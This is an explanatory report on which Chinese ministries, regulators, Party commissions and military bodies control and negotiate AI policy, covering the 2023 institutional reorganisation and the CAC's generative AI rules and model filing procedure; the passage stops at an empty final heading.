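# Who can negotiate AI for China: ministries, regulators and the military

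## Which Chinese bodies hold authority over AI

China has no ministry of artificial intelligence (AI). An internet regulator writes the rules for chatbots, a planning ministry steers investment in data centres, an industry ministry oversees software and electronics, and the armed forces make their own decisions about weapons. Foreign governments that want an AI agreement with China usually start instead with diplomats or, since 2026, trade officials, whose offices control little of the conduct under discussion.

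Who can negotiate for China became a practical question in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, and again in September 2026, when the two governments opened a new dialogue. A promise made in such talks matters if the negotiator who made it can get it carried out at home. In China, that depends on which hierarchy the negotiator belongs to and their rank within it.

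### The Party, the cabinet and the army

Policy begins with the Chinese Communist Party. Its senior leaders sit in the Politburo, and the few most powerful form the Politburo's Standing Committee. Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, China's cabinet, which runs the civilian government and oversees the ministries. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) takes orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), which has the same rank as the State Council, so ministers cannot give the military orders.

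Xi Jinping leads the Party as general secretary and the military as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC). As Party leader, he also outranks the premier, who heads the government. No office below his has authority over both the ministries and the military, so a promise that involves both needs his approval.

The Party commissions, bodies of senior leaders that set policy across several ministries, sit between Xi and the ministries. Sheehan, an analyst, lists their current heads in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the May 2026 summit between Xi and President Donald Trump. Xi chairs the commission on financial and economic affairs, and He Lifeng, a vice premier, runs its office. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the cyberspace commission, which Xi used to chair. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, chairs the science and technology commission.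 The Party also has committees inside the ministries. Sheehan warns that outsiders understand the internal politics poorly and that parts of his account are informed speculation. The warning is fair, since the cyberspace commission, for example, had not had any publicly reported meetings by 2022.

### What the six civilian bodies control

**The Foreign Ministry (MFA)** conducts diplomacy and speaks for China abroad. Its *Main Responsibilities of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* lists nineteen functions. The ministry concludes treaties, organises negotiations on arms control, and guides the foreign affairs work of other State Council departments, so it has a say in how those departments deal with foreigners. The list uses weaker wording for matters that fall in other bodies' fields. On science and technology, the ministry may "report and give suggestions" to the Party's Central Committee and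 the State Council. Once a treaty is in force, it may "organize and coordinate" its fulfilment. Nothing in the list lets it license an AI model, inspect a company or overrule another ministry on a domestic matter.

Within the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Department of Arms Control is responsible for AI, and its head holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Sheehan considers this an improvement on 2024, when the department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side in Geneva. Staff in a regional department know the country they are negotiating with. The ministry lists the functions of one such department as bilateral relations, representations to foreign governments, guidance to embassies and translation.

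**The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)** has the most direct power over AI products. It regulates online content, data and public AI services, and has written binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It also runs the mandatory registration and testing of models before deployment.

*Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, describes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as one institution with two names. It fines companies and meets foreign counterparts under its state name, and serves as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission under its Party name. A 2018 State Council notice placed it directly under the Party's Central Committee, and NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) marks the two names as the same body. As of 2022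 the CAC had never released the document that normally sets out a Chinese agency's duties, structure and staffing, so outsiders have to infer its powers from its behaviour and from statutes (the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the 2021 laws on data security and personal information).

The CAC can act before the statutes provide for it. In July 2021 it opened a security review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi had raised US$4.4 billion in New York, although existing law did not require approval for the share sale. Eight days later it published a draft rule that would require reviews of such listings. After more than a year, the CAC fined DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. The case did not concern AI, but it shows how quickly the CAC can make a large company comply.

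According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), the CAC's AI rules deal with public-facing algorithms and generative AI. They do not cover a model that a company trains and keeps in its laboratory, because it is not a public service. Local offices do most of the enforcement, and The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) reports that their competence varies. For most of its history the CAC focused mainly on political content. That has changed somewhat. Last year two organisations under it, the standards body TC260 and the cybersecurity coordinator CNCERT, published a framework of AI risks that includes loss of human control.

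How well the CAC deals with foreigners is less clear. DigiChina reports that it represents China in international meetings on privacy and data governance, but Sheehan doubts that it has much experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. In the autumn, the State Council appointed Zhang Yongjun deputy director of the CAC in place of Niu Yibing, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026), published on 20 September.

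**The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)** is the planning ministry. Its functions, as published in English, include drafting national development plans, setting the overall scale of fixed investment, arranging public spending on construction and approving key projects. In AI, this work has focused on computing power, first through a programme to build data centres in western China and now through an integrated national computing network.

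After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though this role has not been announced. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but says he cannot confirm it. The public record is consistent with this account. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key AI regulations, and the State Council has put it in charge of the "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The NDRC does not police content or test models.

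Zheng Shanjie, chairman of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), is a protégé of He Lifeng, who ran the commission until 2022 and now holds economic talks with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Xinhua reported on 26 June 2026 that Yue Xiuhu had been appointed a deputy head of the NDRC.

**The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)** regulates telecommunications, software and electronics manufacturing, and oversees the defence industry, according to the US-China Business Council's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT)* (2020). Its functions include handling major cybersecurity incidents and representing China in relevant international organisations, according to its *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology 2022 Annual Budget*. It leads on industrial uses of AI, and institutes under it, such as the China Academy of Information and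 Communications Technology (CAICT), write standards and carry out testing. MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, but the CAC leads in writing and enforcing them.

MIIT lost its minister, Li Lecheng, in the autumn of 2026. He left to become Party secretary of Anhui province on 23 September, according to *安徽省委选出新一届领导班子 李乐成连任一把手* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The legislature's standing committee formally removed him on 6 November, and Lianhe Zaobao's *上海原市长龚正等12名正部级官员履新职* lists no successor among that session's appointments. The ministry gained a vice minister with inside knowledge of AI testing, Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT according to 央广网's *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026).

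**The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST)** runs state research programmes and was the main ministry for AI policy until a few years ago. It was probably the main author of the 2017 national AI plan. According to MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024), the 2023 reorganisation put science policy under a Party commission, and MOST became that commission's office and stopped managing individual projects. It still funds large national projects and advises the leadership on scientific trends.

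AI regulation has mostly moved away from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). MOST led the early push for ethics reviews of sensitive research, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) took the lead on AI's own ethics rules. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, lists MOST as one of ten partners in drafting them. The minister, Yin Hejun, also directs the Party commission's office, so MOST may have gained access to top leaders even as it lost influence over rule-making.

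**The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM)** handles trade policy and export controls, and writes none of the main rules on AI models. It entered AI diplomacy through trade. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong announced that the September AI dialogue with the US had taken place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The ministry's veteran negotiator is Li Chenggang, whom the State Council reappointed as international trade representative that month.

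### Rank

Every office in China has a formal rank, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other orders. Ministries and provinces have the same rank, so a ministry cannot issue binding orders to another ministry or to a provincial government. Within a ministry, the minister ranks highest, followed by the vice ministers and then the directors-general, who each head one department.

Suppose a director-general at the MFA tells an American delegation that Chinese AI companies will share the results of their safety tests. The director-general commands only one department's staff. The companies answer to the CAC and MIIT, whose own directors-general have no duty to act on the word of a colleague from another ministry. The request has to go up to the foreign minister, who can try to persuade the other ministers or ask someone above them all to decide. Any of the ministries can delay it by disagreeing.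 The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* lists this "stove-piping", in which business moves up and down within a ministry but rarely between ministries, among the system's governance problems, along with bureaucratic competition and the distorting influence of rank.

At home, officials usually get round this through joint signature, in which several bodies sign the same document and each then has its own reason to enforce it. MIIT, the CAC, the NDRC, MOFCOM and others did this in January 2026 with MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT did it again in May with a policy on AI agents, the consultancy Trivium China reported. Joint signature takes time, and every signatory can object to the wording, so a delegation abroad cannot repeat the process overnight when the other side proposes a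 new sentence.

The leadership can instead name a lead person (*qiantouren*) for negotiations, a senior official who heads the Chinese side across ministries. A vice premier such as He Lifeng outranks ministers and can ask things of them that a fellow minister cannot. The leadership can also raise an official's personal rank. Li Chenggang is a vice minister within MOFCOM but holds ministerial level as trade representative, according to Global Times' *Li Chenggang appointed as China's international trade representative at ministerial level*. That rank lets him meet another country's minister as an equal but gives him no authority over MIIT or the CAC.

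Some bodies also have more influence over AI than their formal rank suggests. Sheehan places the CAC and the NDRC slightly above the other ministries on AI because of their importance to it, and according to The Diplomat, the CAC has more political weight than a state ministry because it is a Party body. The way disputes are settled supports this. A vice premier can settle a dispute between the MFA and MIIT because both belong to the State Council, but the CAC belongs to the Party's Central Committee, so a dispute with it probably has to go to a Party leader.

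### Three meanings of "commit"

People ask whether a Chinese official can "commit" China, and the word covers three different acts.

1. To state a position is to say what China thinks or favours, for instance that humans should stay in control of AI. Nobody in Beijing has to change what they are doing as a result.
2. To promise conduct is to say what China will do or will refrain from doing. The speaker needs instructions from above, and other governments can later hold China to the words.
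3. To make others carry the promise out is to have, or to obtain, the power to order the ministries, companies or soldiers whose behaviour must change.

In November 2026, Bessent said that the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A Chinese diplomat can call such warnings useful without committing China to send them. To keep such a commitment, China would need someone who can require companies to report incidents, since their engineers will probably be the first to know, and who can then get the reports released to a foreign government.

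The legislature's standing committee approved the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on the same day it removed Li Lecheng. Such approval makes a promise a legal obligation of the state, but the ministries still have to carry it out, and the MFA can only coordinate them.

The powers can also fall to different people. Sheehan says that those in the Chinese system best placed to deal with Americans often lack real power, while those with power often lack the experience or inclination to deal with foreigners. This is one outside analyst's judgement. The MFA's list of functions supports the first point, and the CAC, which publishes no such list, is the best example of the second.

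### Who controls each subject and who speaks on it

No Chinese document sets out which body is responsible for each AI subject. The table below is based on the bodies' functions, the rules they have signed and the talks they have attended. The column on who speaks abroad is the less certain of the two.

| Subject | Body that controls it | Body that speaks on it abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI services | CAC; the NDRC, MIIT and others co-sign its rules | MFA on AI governance in general; CAC on internet and data regulation |
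| Model training, before release | No single body; MIIT leads on ethics review of high-risk work | MFA; since September 2026 also the economic and trade negotiators |
| Computing power | NDRC for data centres and the national computing network; MIIT for the electronics industry | MOFCOM, as a matter of trade |
| Research | MOST, as office of the Party's science commission | MOST, which sent a vice minister to the 2023 AI summit in Britain; MFA |
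| Export controls | MOFCOM | MOFCOM |
| Cyber incidents | CAC and MIIT, with overlapping duties | MFA and CAC; the Ministry of Public Security on crime |
| Military use | CMC, through the PLA | MFA on arms control; the Ministry of National Defence in military talks |

Export controls are the one subject where the same body clearly both negotiates and has the authority to carry out what it agrees. A MOFCOM negotiator who promises to ease a licence is promising something MOFCOM itself controls. On military use, a diplomat may negotiate the text of an arms control agreement, but the PLA would have to comply with it. MIIT oversees the defence industry's factories but not the forces that use what they make.

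Several bodies have a role in cyber incidents. The Cybersecurity Law gives the CAC overall coordination, MIIT's functions include handling major incidents, the police pursue crimes, and the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for software vulnerabilities. Each would have some claim to be informed of an attack by an AI system.

Authority over model training is the hardest to assign. The CAC's powers cover services that reach the public. The nearest thing to a rule for earlier stages is the ethics review that MIIT and nine other departments introduced in 2026, which sends high-risk work to a panel of experts, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* lists three kinds of sensitive development work: systems joining humans and AI that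 strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions or health; models able to mobilise the public or steer opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety risks. All three are defined by what a system does to people or where it will operate. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, could fit one of these categories, but not because of its capability alone.

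Foreign governments care a good deal about the stage before a model's release. Bessent expects the new dialogue to cover how each side tests advanced models during that stage. Sheehan would choose the CAC as the Chinese counterpart on that subject, perhaps at the head of a working group, with the NDRC or the MFA's arms control department leading the whole delegation. The September dialogue instead took place in the trade consultations, and MOFCOM announced it.

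## The 2023 reorganisation that put science policy under a Party commission

Much of this division of labour dates from March 2023, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued a plan to reorganise Party and state institutions. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the plan, but the plan reassigned responsibility for research policy, high-tech industry and data, all of which AI depends on, and moved the top level of science policy from the cabinet to the Party.

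The National People's Congress voted only on the plan's changes to the State Council, which included rebuilding the science ministry, MOST. Changes to Party bodies need no such vote. NPC Observer (2023) pointed out during the session that the fuller Party plan was still unpublished. The deputies knew from an official explanation that MOST would serve a new Party commission, but the full text came out on 16 March, after the session had ended. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, mistakenly notes in its English translation, *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, that the legislature passed the whole document.

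### A commission with a ministry for an office

State Councillor Xiao Jie told lawmakers that foreign competition and "containment and suppression" called for a smoother chain of command in science, according to China's State Council. Caixin Global (2023) pointed to a domestic problem, with national research tasks scattered among many ministries that each had their own plans and projects.

The leadership responded by creating the Central Science and Technology Commission. In the plan's Chinese text, it is a Central Committee body for decision-making, deliberation and coordination. It coordinates the national laboratories and the integration of civilian and military science. It "studies and deliberates" on major science strategies, plans and policies, but has the stronger power to "study and determine" national strategic tasks and major research projects. Its clearest decision-making power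 is therefore over which big projects the state pursues. Strategies and policies presumably go on to the Politburo or its Standing Committee for approval.

The commission replaced four leading groups, which are committees of senior officials that coordinate policy between ministries. Premier Li Keqiang had chaired the main one, so the change also took science policy away from the premier (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023, *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*). The commission also took charge of two expert bodies, one on science advice and one on research ethics. The ethics body had belonged to the State Council.

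The whole of MOST became the commission's office, and it gave up much of the work that had brought it into contact with companies. The industry ministry, MIIT, took over planning for high-tech industries and the supervision of science parks and technology markets. The agriculture ministry, the health commission and others took over research policy in their own fields, and the labour ministry took over the recruitment of foreign experts. MOST also handed over four of its subordinate centres. It kept basic research, the national laboratories, the largest state research projects, research integrity and international science cooperation. It can therefore still meet foreign governments to discuss research, but MIIT is now the more natural ministry to ask about how Chinese companies develop AI products.

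The handover took months. Trivium China's *MoSTly done* (2023) reported that the general offices of the Party and the State Council issued the details for five central bodies, including MIIT, in October 2023.

The plan created a separate body for data, the National Data Administration, which the NDRC manages. It coordinates basic data rules, the sharing and use of data, and planning for the digital economy. Some of these duties came from the NDRC, including the siting of digital infrastructure. Others came from the Party side of the CAC, which gave up digital development work such as smart cities and data exchange between government departments. The CAC kept its work on content and security.

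In October 2026 the state added a company, National Data Group, to the data administration. The company's main business is developing and using data resources, and its shareholders include three state telecoms companies and two electricity grid companies. Tencent News reported that Chen Ronghui, a deputy head of the data administration since December 2023, became its general manager.

### The four commissions that touch AI

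Three other Party commissions, on cyberspace, foreign affairs and national security, have a say in AI. More is known about who chairs them than about what happens at their meetings.

| Commission | Chair | Office | Meetings publicly known | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Ding Xuexiang | MOST | At least three by January 2024, perhaps one a quarter | Almost nothing in its own name |
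| Cyberspace affairs | Cai Qi | CAC | Few; a cybersecurity meeting in July 2023 that members attended | Rules and penalties, under the CAC's name |
| Foreign affairs | Xi Jinping | Central Foreign Affairs Office | A first meeting in May 2018, few since | Summaries in state media |
| National security | Xi Jinping | Its own general office | A first meeting in April 2014, a few since, including May 2023 | Summaries in state media |

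Outsiders did not learn who led the science commission for fifteen months, until Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancement* (2024) identified Ding as its director. He still held the title in January 2026, when he addressed a national science conference, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). *Key Sci-tech Tasks Set for 2026* (Li and Liu, 2026) reported that Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, gave the work report at the same conference and that participants planned for the years to 2030.

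Most of what outsiders know about the commission's work comes from passing mentions by lower offices, which Goodrich (2024) collected in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*. A Beijing city report showed that the commission had met at least three times by January 2024, and he infers from this and other local reports that it meets quarterly. The Ministry of Natural Resources disclosed that it had a seat, but no full list of members had appeared when he wrote. The commission had approved a national project on mining deep underground and development plans for Beijing and Shanghai, and its office had approved a laboratory in Xinjiang for very deep oil drilling. Goodrich found almost no public reference to the commission in connection with AI or semiconductors. He is nearly certain that it works on both in private, which is plausible given its mandate,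 but he has no document confirming this.

The commission's authority over military research is also uncertain, although its mandate includes integrating civilian and military science. Naughton and colleagues saw early signs that it would represent civilian interests and leave military projects to older bodies. The Central Military Commission has a science and technology commission with a confusingly similar name. In October 2026, the Party expelled Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe, who had led the military's science and technology commission.

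The leadership created the cyberspace commission in its present form in March 2018 by upgrading an earlier leading group, according to Beijing Review's *New Cyberspace Affairs Head* (2018). Cai Qi replaced Xi Jinping as chair in the first half of 2023, according to unnamed sources cited in South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say*. The government did not announce the change at the time. In July 2023, Xinhua reported that Cai had read out a directive from Xi at a cybersecurity meeting, but it did not mention a new chair.

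This commission is the most visible of the four because its office doubles as a regulator. Zhuang Rongwen heads the office and is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. In December 2026 he wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that his work had expanded from online information to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents. That is a broad claim to authority over AI, although the office's binding rules mostly concern services offered to the public.

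Xi has kept the chairs of the other two commissions. Both have a basis in state law. The National Security Law of 2015 and the Foreign Relations Law of 2023 each assign decisions in their field to a "central leading body", a phrase that refers to the Party commission without naming it. The Data Security Law of 2021 gives the national security body a similar role over data. According to Xinhua's summary, the national security commission's meeting in May 2023 called for better governance of data and AI security, an early sign that the commission treated AI as part of its remit. Wang Yi took charge of the foreign affairs commission's office in January 2023 and became foreign minister again that July. The office took part in the Geneva AI talks of May 2024.

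### "AI Plus", from the Politburo to the ministries

The best-documented case of an AI policy moving down through this system is "AI Plus", the "AI+" plan that the NDRC runs.

On 25 April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on the development and regulation of AI. At these sessions an outside academic or a government expert lectures the leaders, and the choice of subject can signal which issues the leadership considers important, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Lower officials then use Xi's speech as guidance. The Politburo had held one earlier session on AI, in October 2018. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that no other frontier technology has been the theme twice.

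Xi's emphasis changed between 2018 and 2025. In 2018 he presented AI as a strategic technology that would decide whether China could seize the next industrial revolution. In 2025 he asked for concentrated work on advanced chips and basic software, innovation led by companies, more computing power and shared data, and AI development in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. Four days after setting out these priorities, he visited an incubator for AI companies in Shanghai.

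The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the "AI Plus" measures at the end of July 2025 and published them in August. The Politburo study session probably raised the priority of a policy that the government was already preparing, rather than starting it. Premier Li Qiang had announced an "AI Plus" initiative in his work report to the legislature in March 2024, more than a year before the session. Party leaders had seen the idea too, because the Politburo discusses each year's work report in draft.

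In February 2026 the State Council held its own study session on "AI Plus", with Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as lecturer. According to the Hong Kong news service etnet, Li asked for large-scale commercial use, better coordination of data, computing power and electricity, support for open-source AI, and improved AI laws. In his March work report, he promised to extend the programme. *2026中國兩會* (2026), from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, connects that report with the proposals for the new five-year plan, which call for AI laws, policies and ethics rules. The Party's Central Committee adopted the proposals in October 2025. The government then wrote the plan and submitted it to the legislature.

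The ministries' own documents, such as the "AI + Manufacturing" opinions of January 2026, ranked lowest. A factory manager has to read documents like these to learn what "AI Plus" requires, because Xi's speech gives only the general direction.

No public account of the period between April and July 2025 shows who wrote the draft, which ministries objected, or whether Ding's or Cai's commission discussed it. The NDRC's apparent but unannounced work as coordinator could have taken place in these months, and so could a meeting of the science commission. Outside observers could not distinguish a programme that a commission had shaped in detail from one that the NDRC had drafted and the commissions had never seen.

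Xi's instructions reach the regulator more directly in cyberspace policy. He led a Politburo session on the governance of online content in November 2025, and a year later Zhuang's article in *Qiushi* cited Xi's speech as the basis for the CAC's work. No cabinet document was needed in between, because the Party office that receives the instructions is also the regulator.

China's top leaders can also set a goal without assigning it to a ministry. *2026世界人工智能大会观察*, by the Xinhua reporters 王, 姚 and colleagues (2026), reports that Xi said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that measures to prevent loss of control of AI must be improved in good time. The CAC, MIIT and MOST could each claim that task.

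### How much the commissions decide

Several scholars regard the commissions as the real decision-makers. Qian (2023), in *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System*, calls the science commission the highest authority in its field, with jurisdiction over MOST. Naughton and colleagues take a similar view, based on the commission's legal form. They argue that a leading group mostly coordinates, whereas a commission makes policy and can issue authoritative documents and regulations in its own name. They conclude that the State Council is no longer the main body for the overall design of science policy.

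Naughton and colleagues see the new commission as the fourth body of a kind that Chinese leaders have created each time they felt under severe pressure from abroad. The Party set up an earlier one in 1962, under Premier Zhou Enlai, to develop nuclear weapons and missiles. It coordinated 26 ministries and about 900 other entities, and it succeeded.

MacroPolo adds that the commission can steer research funds, and that other ministries will read a MOST document as the wish of the Politburo's Standing Committee because MOST is the commission's office. That would solve the old problem of leading groups, which had to coordinate agencies of roughly equal rank. By 2024 MIIT, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had adopted guidelines that stressed the commission's oversight of national research projects. These guidelines are the best evidence on this side of the debate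 because they show ministries changing their own procedures.

That evidence concerns research grants, though. Nobody has produced a comparable case in which the science commission made a ministry change a rule on AI products, and its power to issue regulations in its own name is weak evidence until it publicly uses that power on AI. Its reach has limits even in science. Goodrich notes that the NDRC still appears to control the approval of major scientific facilities.

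The early forecasts also wrongly assumed that Xi would lead the commission. Naughton and colleagues expected it to become dominant "assuming Xi will be at the helm", and Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* made the same assumption. Xi gave the post to Ding. Ding is close to Xi and outranks every minister, so the commission is not weak. But he is also the executive vice premier and could give many of the same instructions from the State Council, so when a ministry complies, it's hard to tell which of his offices it is obeying.

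Evidence from both officials and outside analysts supports the view that the commissions are mainly coordinating bodies. Zhuang, who has run the cyberspace commission's office since 2018, wrote in *Qiushi* that the worst problems online often involve several departments, and he asked for better systems for sharing information, consulting and enforcing the law together. If the commission could order the departments to cooperate, he would have less reason to ask. Naughton and colleagues themselves expected bureaucratic conflicts to continue in different arenas, and MacroPolo doubted that the many bodies involved would faithfully carry out their roles.

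There is little evidence so far that Party control has changed results. *The Communist Party's Steering of China's Science, Technology, and Innovation System* (2024), a joint study by IGCC, a University of California institute, and MERICS, a Berlin think tank, found that scientific institutions had been visibly politicised, but with no discernible effect yet on scientific output. It appeared only a year after the reorganisation, so it is weak evidence about longer-term effects.

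Each view seems right about a different kind of decision. The science commission probably decides which large research projects the state will fund, because the plan gives it that power and ministries have adjusted to it. Ministries and the CAC do the visible work of drafting, signing and enforcing rules for AI companies, while the commissions probably set priorities and settle some disputes. The cyberspace commission doesn't fit either view neatly, because its staff are the CAC. There would be good reason to revise this assessment if a commission published an order overruling a ministry on AI, or if a reliable account of the "AI Plus" drafting showed that the text came from a commission.

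A foreign government that asked to meet the science commission would most likely meet officials from MOST. They would have the authority to discuss joint research. If asked how a Chinese company tests a model before release, they would have to refer the question up to Ding or across to MIIT and the CAC.

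## The 2023 rules on generative AI

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven state bodies issued in July 2023, are the main rules on how Chinese companies must test a model before release. They give the CAC its strongest authority over AI developers. That authority applies once a company offers a model to the public, and does not cover research or models that a company keeps to itself.

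### From the CAC's draft to a joint order

The CAC published a draft in its own name on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. A CAC meeting adopted the regulation on 23 May. The final order records that six other bodies agreed to it: the NDRC, the Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security (the police ministry) and the National Radio and Television Administration, which regulates broadcasting. The heads of all seven signed it on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August.

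The text changed a good deal in those three months. The table compares the draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | CAC draft, April 2023 | Joint text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, in wording that lawyers read differently | Services to the public in mainland China; research and in-house use expressly left out |
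| Training data | The provider must guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | The provider must take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that the content does not recur | Remove the content, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Security assessment | Every service, before it opens to the public | Only services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
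| Penalties where no other law provides them | Fines, and an order to suspend or end the service | Warnings, orders to correct, and suspension |

Most of the changes lightened the duties, but a few additions were meant to promote AI development. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final text cites the Science and Technology Progress Law as a legal basis and adds articles encouraging innovation, shared technical platforms and international exchange. These are concerns of MOST, MIIT and the NDRC far more than of an internet censor.

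Outside observers can only infer who pressed for the milder text. Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, had to guess what companies and legal experts had told the CAC from their public statements. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, credit the public comments for the revision in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, instead note that the text came out on 13 July, a day after Premier Li Qiang had spoken in support of the big technology companies and the NDRC had endorsed some of their projects.

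The coincidence is suggestive but weak evidence, because the heads of the seven bodies had signed two days before Li spoke. The signatures are better evidence. The CAC needed six other bodies to agree, at least three of which are responsible for promoting Chinese technology, and each could delay the text until it was satisfied. That would explain both the new articles and the lighter duties, though no public document shows which ministry asked for what.

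### Filing, step by step

The legal basis for filing is thin. Article 17 of the Measures requires any generative AI service "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms under an earlier regulation. The CAC has developed this clause into a separate procedure, a review of the whole service that companies must complete before launch.

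1. **The company works out whether it must file.** Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a guide for businesses, sets out the practice. A company must file if it serves the public in mainland China with a model that it trained, or with an open-source model that nobody has filed. If it only calls a filed model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, it registers its application with the local cyberspace office, which is a lighter procedure. A company that runs a chatbot for its own staff does neither. In between are companies that retrain a filed model for their own purposes, and no published rule fixes how much retraining turns a registration into a filing.

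2. **The company tests the service, or pays someone to do it.** The standards body TC260 laid down the method in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which a national standard has since replaced. Testers drew at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The questions covered 31 risks, among them political content that offends "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer.

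3. **The company applies to the cyberspace office of its province.** The file describes where the model came from, its training data, what the service can do, and how the company controls content and risk.

4. **The authorities review the file.** The provincial office takes the first look and the CAC in Beijing completes the national filing. In the city of Beijing, where the local office gives applicants individual guidance, the average time had come down to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

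5. **The CAC publishes the result.** The company must then display the model's name and filing number to its users. It also remains open to inspection. Under Article 19 it must explain its training data and the workings of its algorithms if officials ask.

China had 748 filed generative AI services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By the end of October 2026 it had 1,245, plus 955 registered applications, according to CAC figures reported in ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). These are totals of services, not models or companies, since one developer can file several services. The CAC doesn't publish how many services it rejects, so the totals are a poor guide to how strict the review is.

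Companies have good reason to comply. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses in AI applications, with failure to file or register among its first targets. According to Mondaq, officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products of all kinds by the end of the first stage. Officials can also work through intermediaries such as app stores. Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) reports that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect. The store told the developers that they lacked required permits, including one from MIIT.

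### What the research exemption leaves out

Under the third paragraph of Article 2, the Measures do not apply when trade associations, companies, universities, research institutes, cultural institutions or professional bodies develop or use generative AI but have not provided a generative AI service to the public in mainland China.

The exemption covers companies as well as academics, and use as well as development. The only condition is that they provide no service to the public in mainland China, so a model's size, its abilities and the number of employees who rely on it make no difference. A model that a Chinese company offers only to customers abroad also seems to be exempt.

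Lawyers disagree about how new this was. DigiChina's translation has the draft applying to "the research, development, and use of products", which suggests that the CAC meant to regulate laboratories. The Chinese sentence can also mean that the rules cover development and use only where they lead to a public service. The law firm Zhong Lun read it that way in April 2023, in *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》* (2023), and thought that in-house and research use were probably already outside the rules. On that reading, companies gained little beyond certainty in July, but Duan and colleagues' firm expected that certainty to make compliance much easier while a model was still in development.

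Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, uses it to write its own software, and releases it as a public chatbot in September. The model goes through the CAC's filing procedure shortly before September. The CAC can then ask about the training, but the company has already been using the model for half a year. If the company sells an older model and keeps the new one for itself, the new one never goes through filing.

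This affects what a Chinese negotiator can promise. If China promised that public chatbots would refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, the CAC could enforce the promise through a procedure that every large developer already knows. No such procedure exists for enforcing a promise that Chinese companies would assess a frontier model before training it or deploying it on their own networks. The CAC could not cite the Measures to a company that refused, and the Foreign Ministry has no authority over companies.

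Chinese officials do not always wait for a legal basis, as the DiDi case shows. If the leadership wanted the five or six largest developers to test their internal models, it could summon their executives and tell them to, and they would probably obey. But such an instruction could lapse without notice, and a foreign government would have no text to read and would have to trust that the instruction existed.

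### What later rules have added

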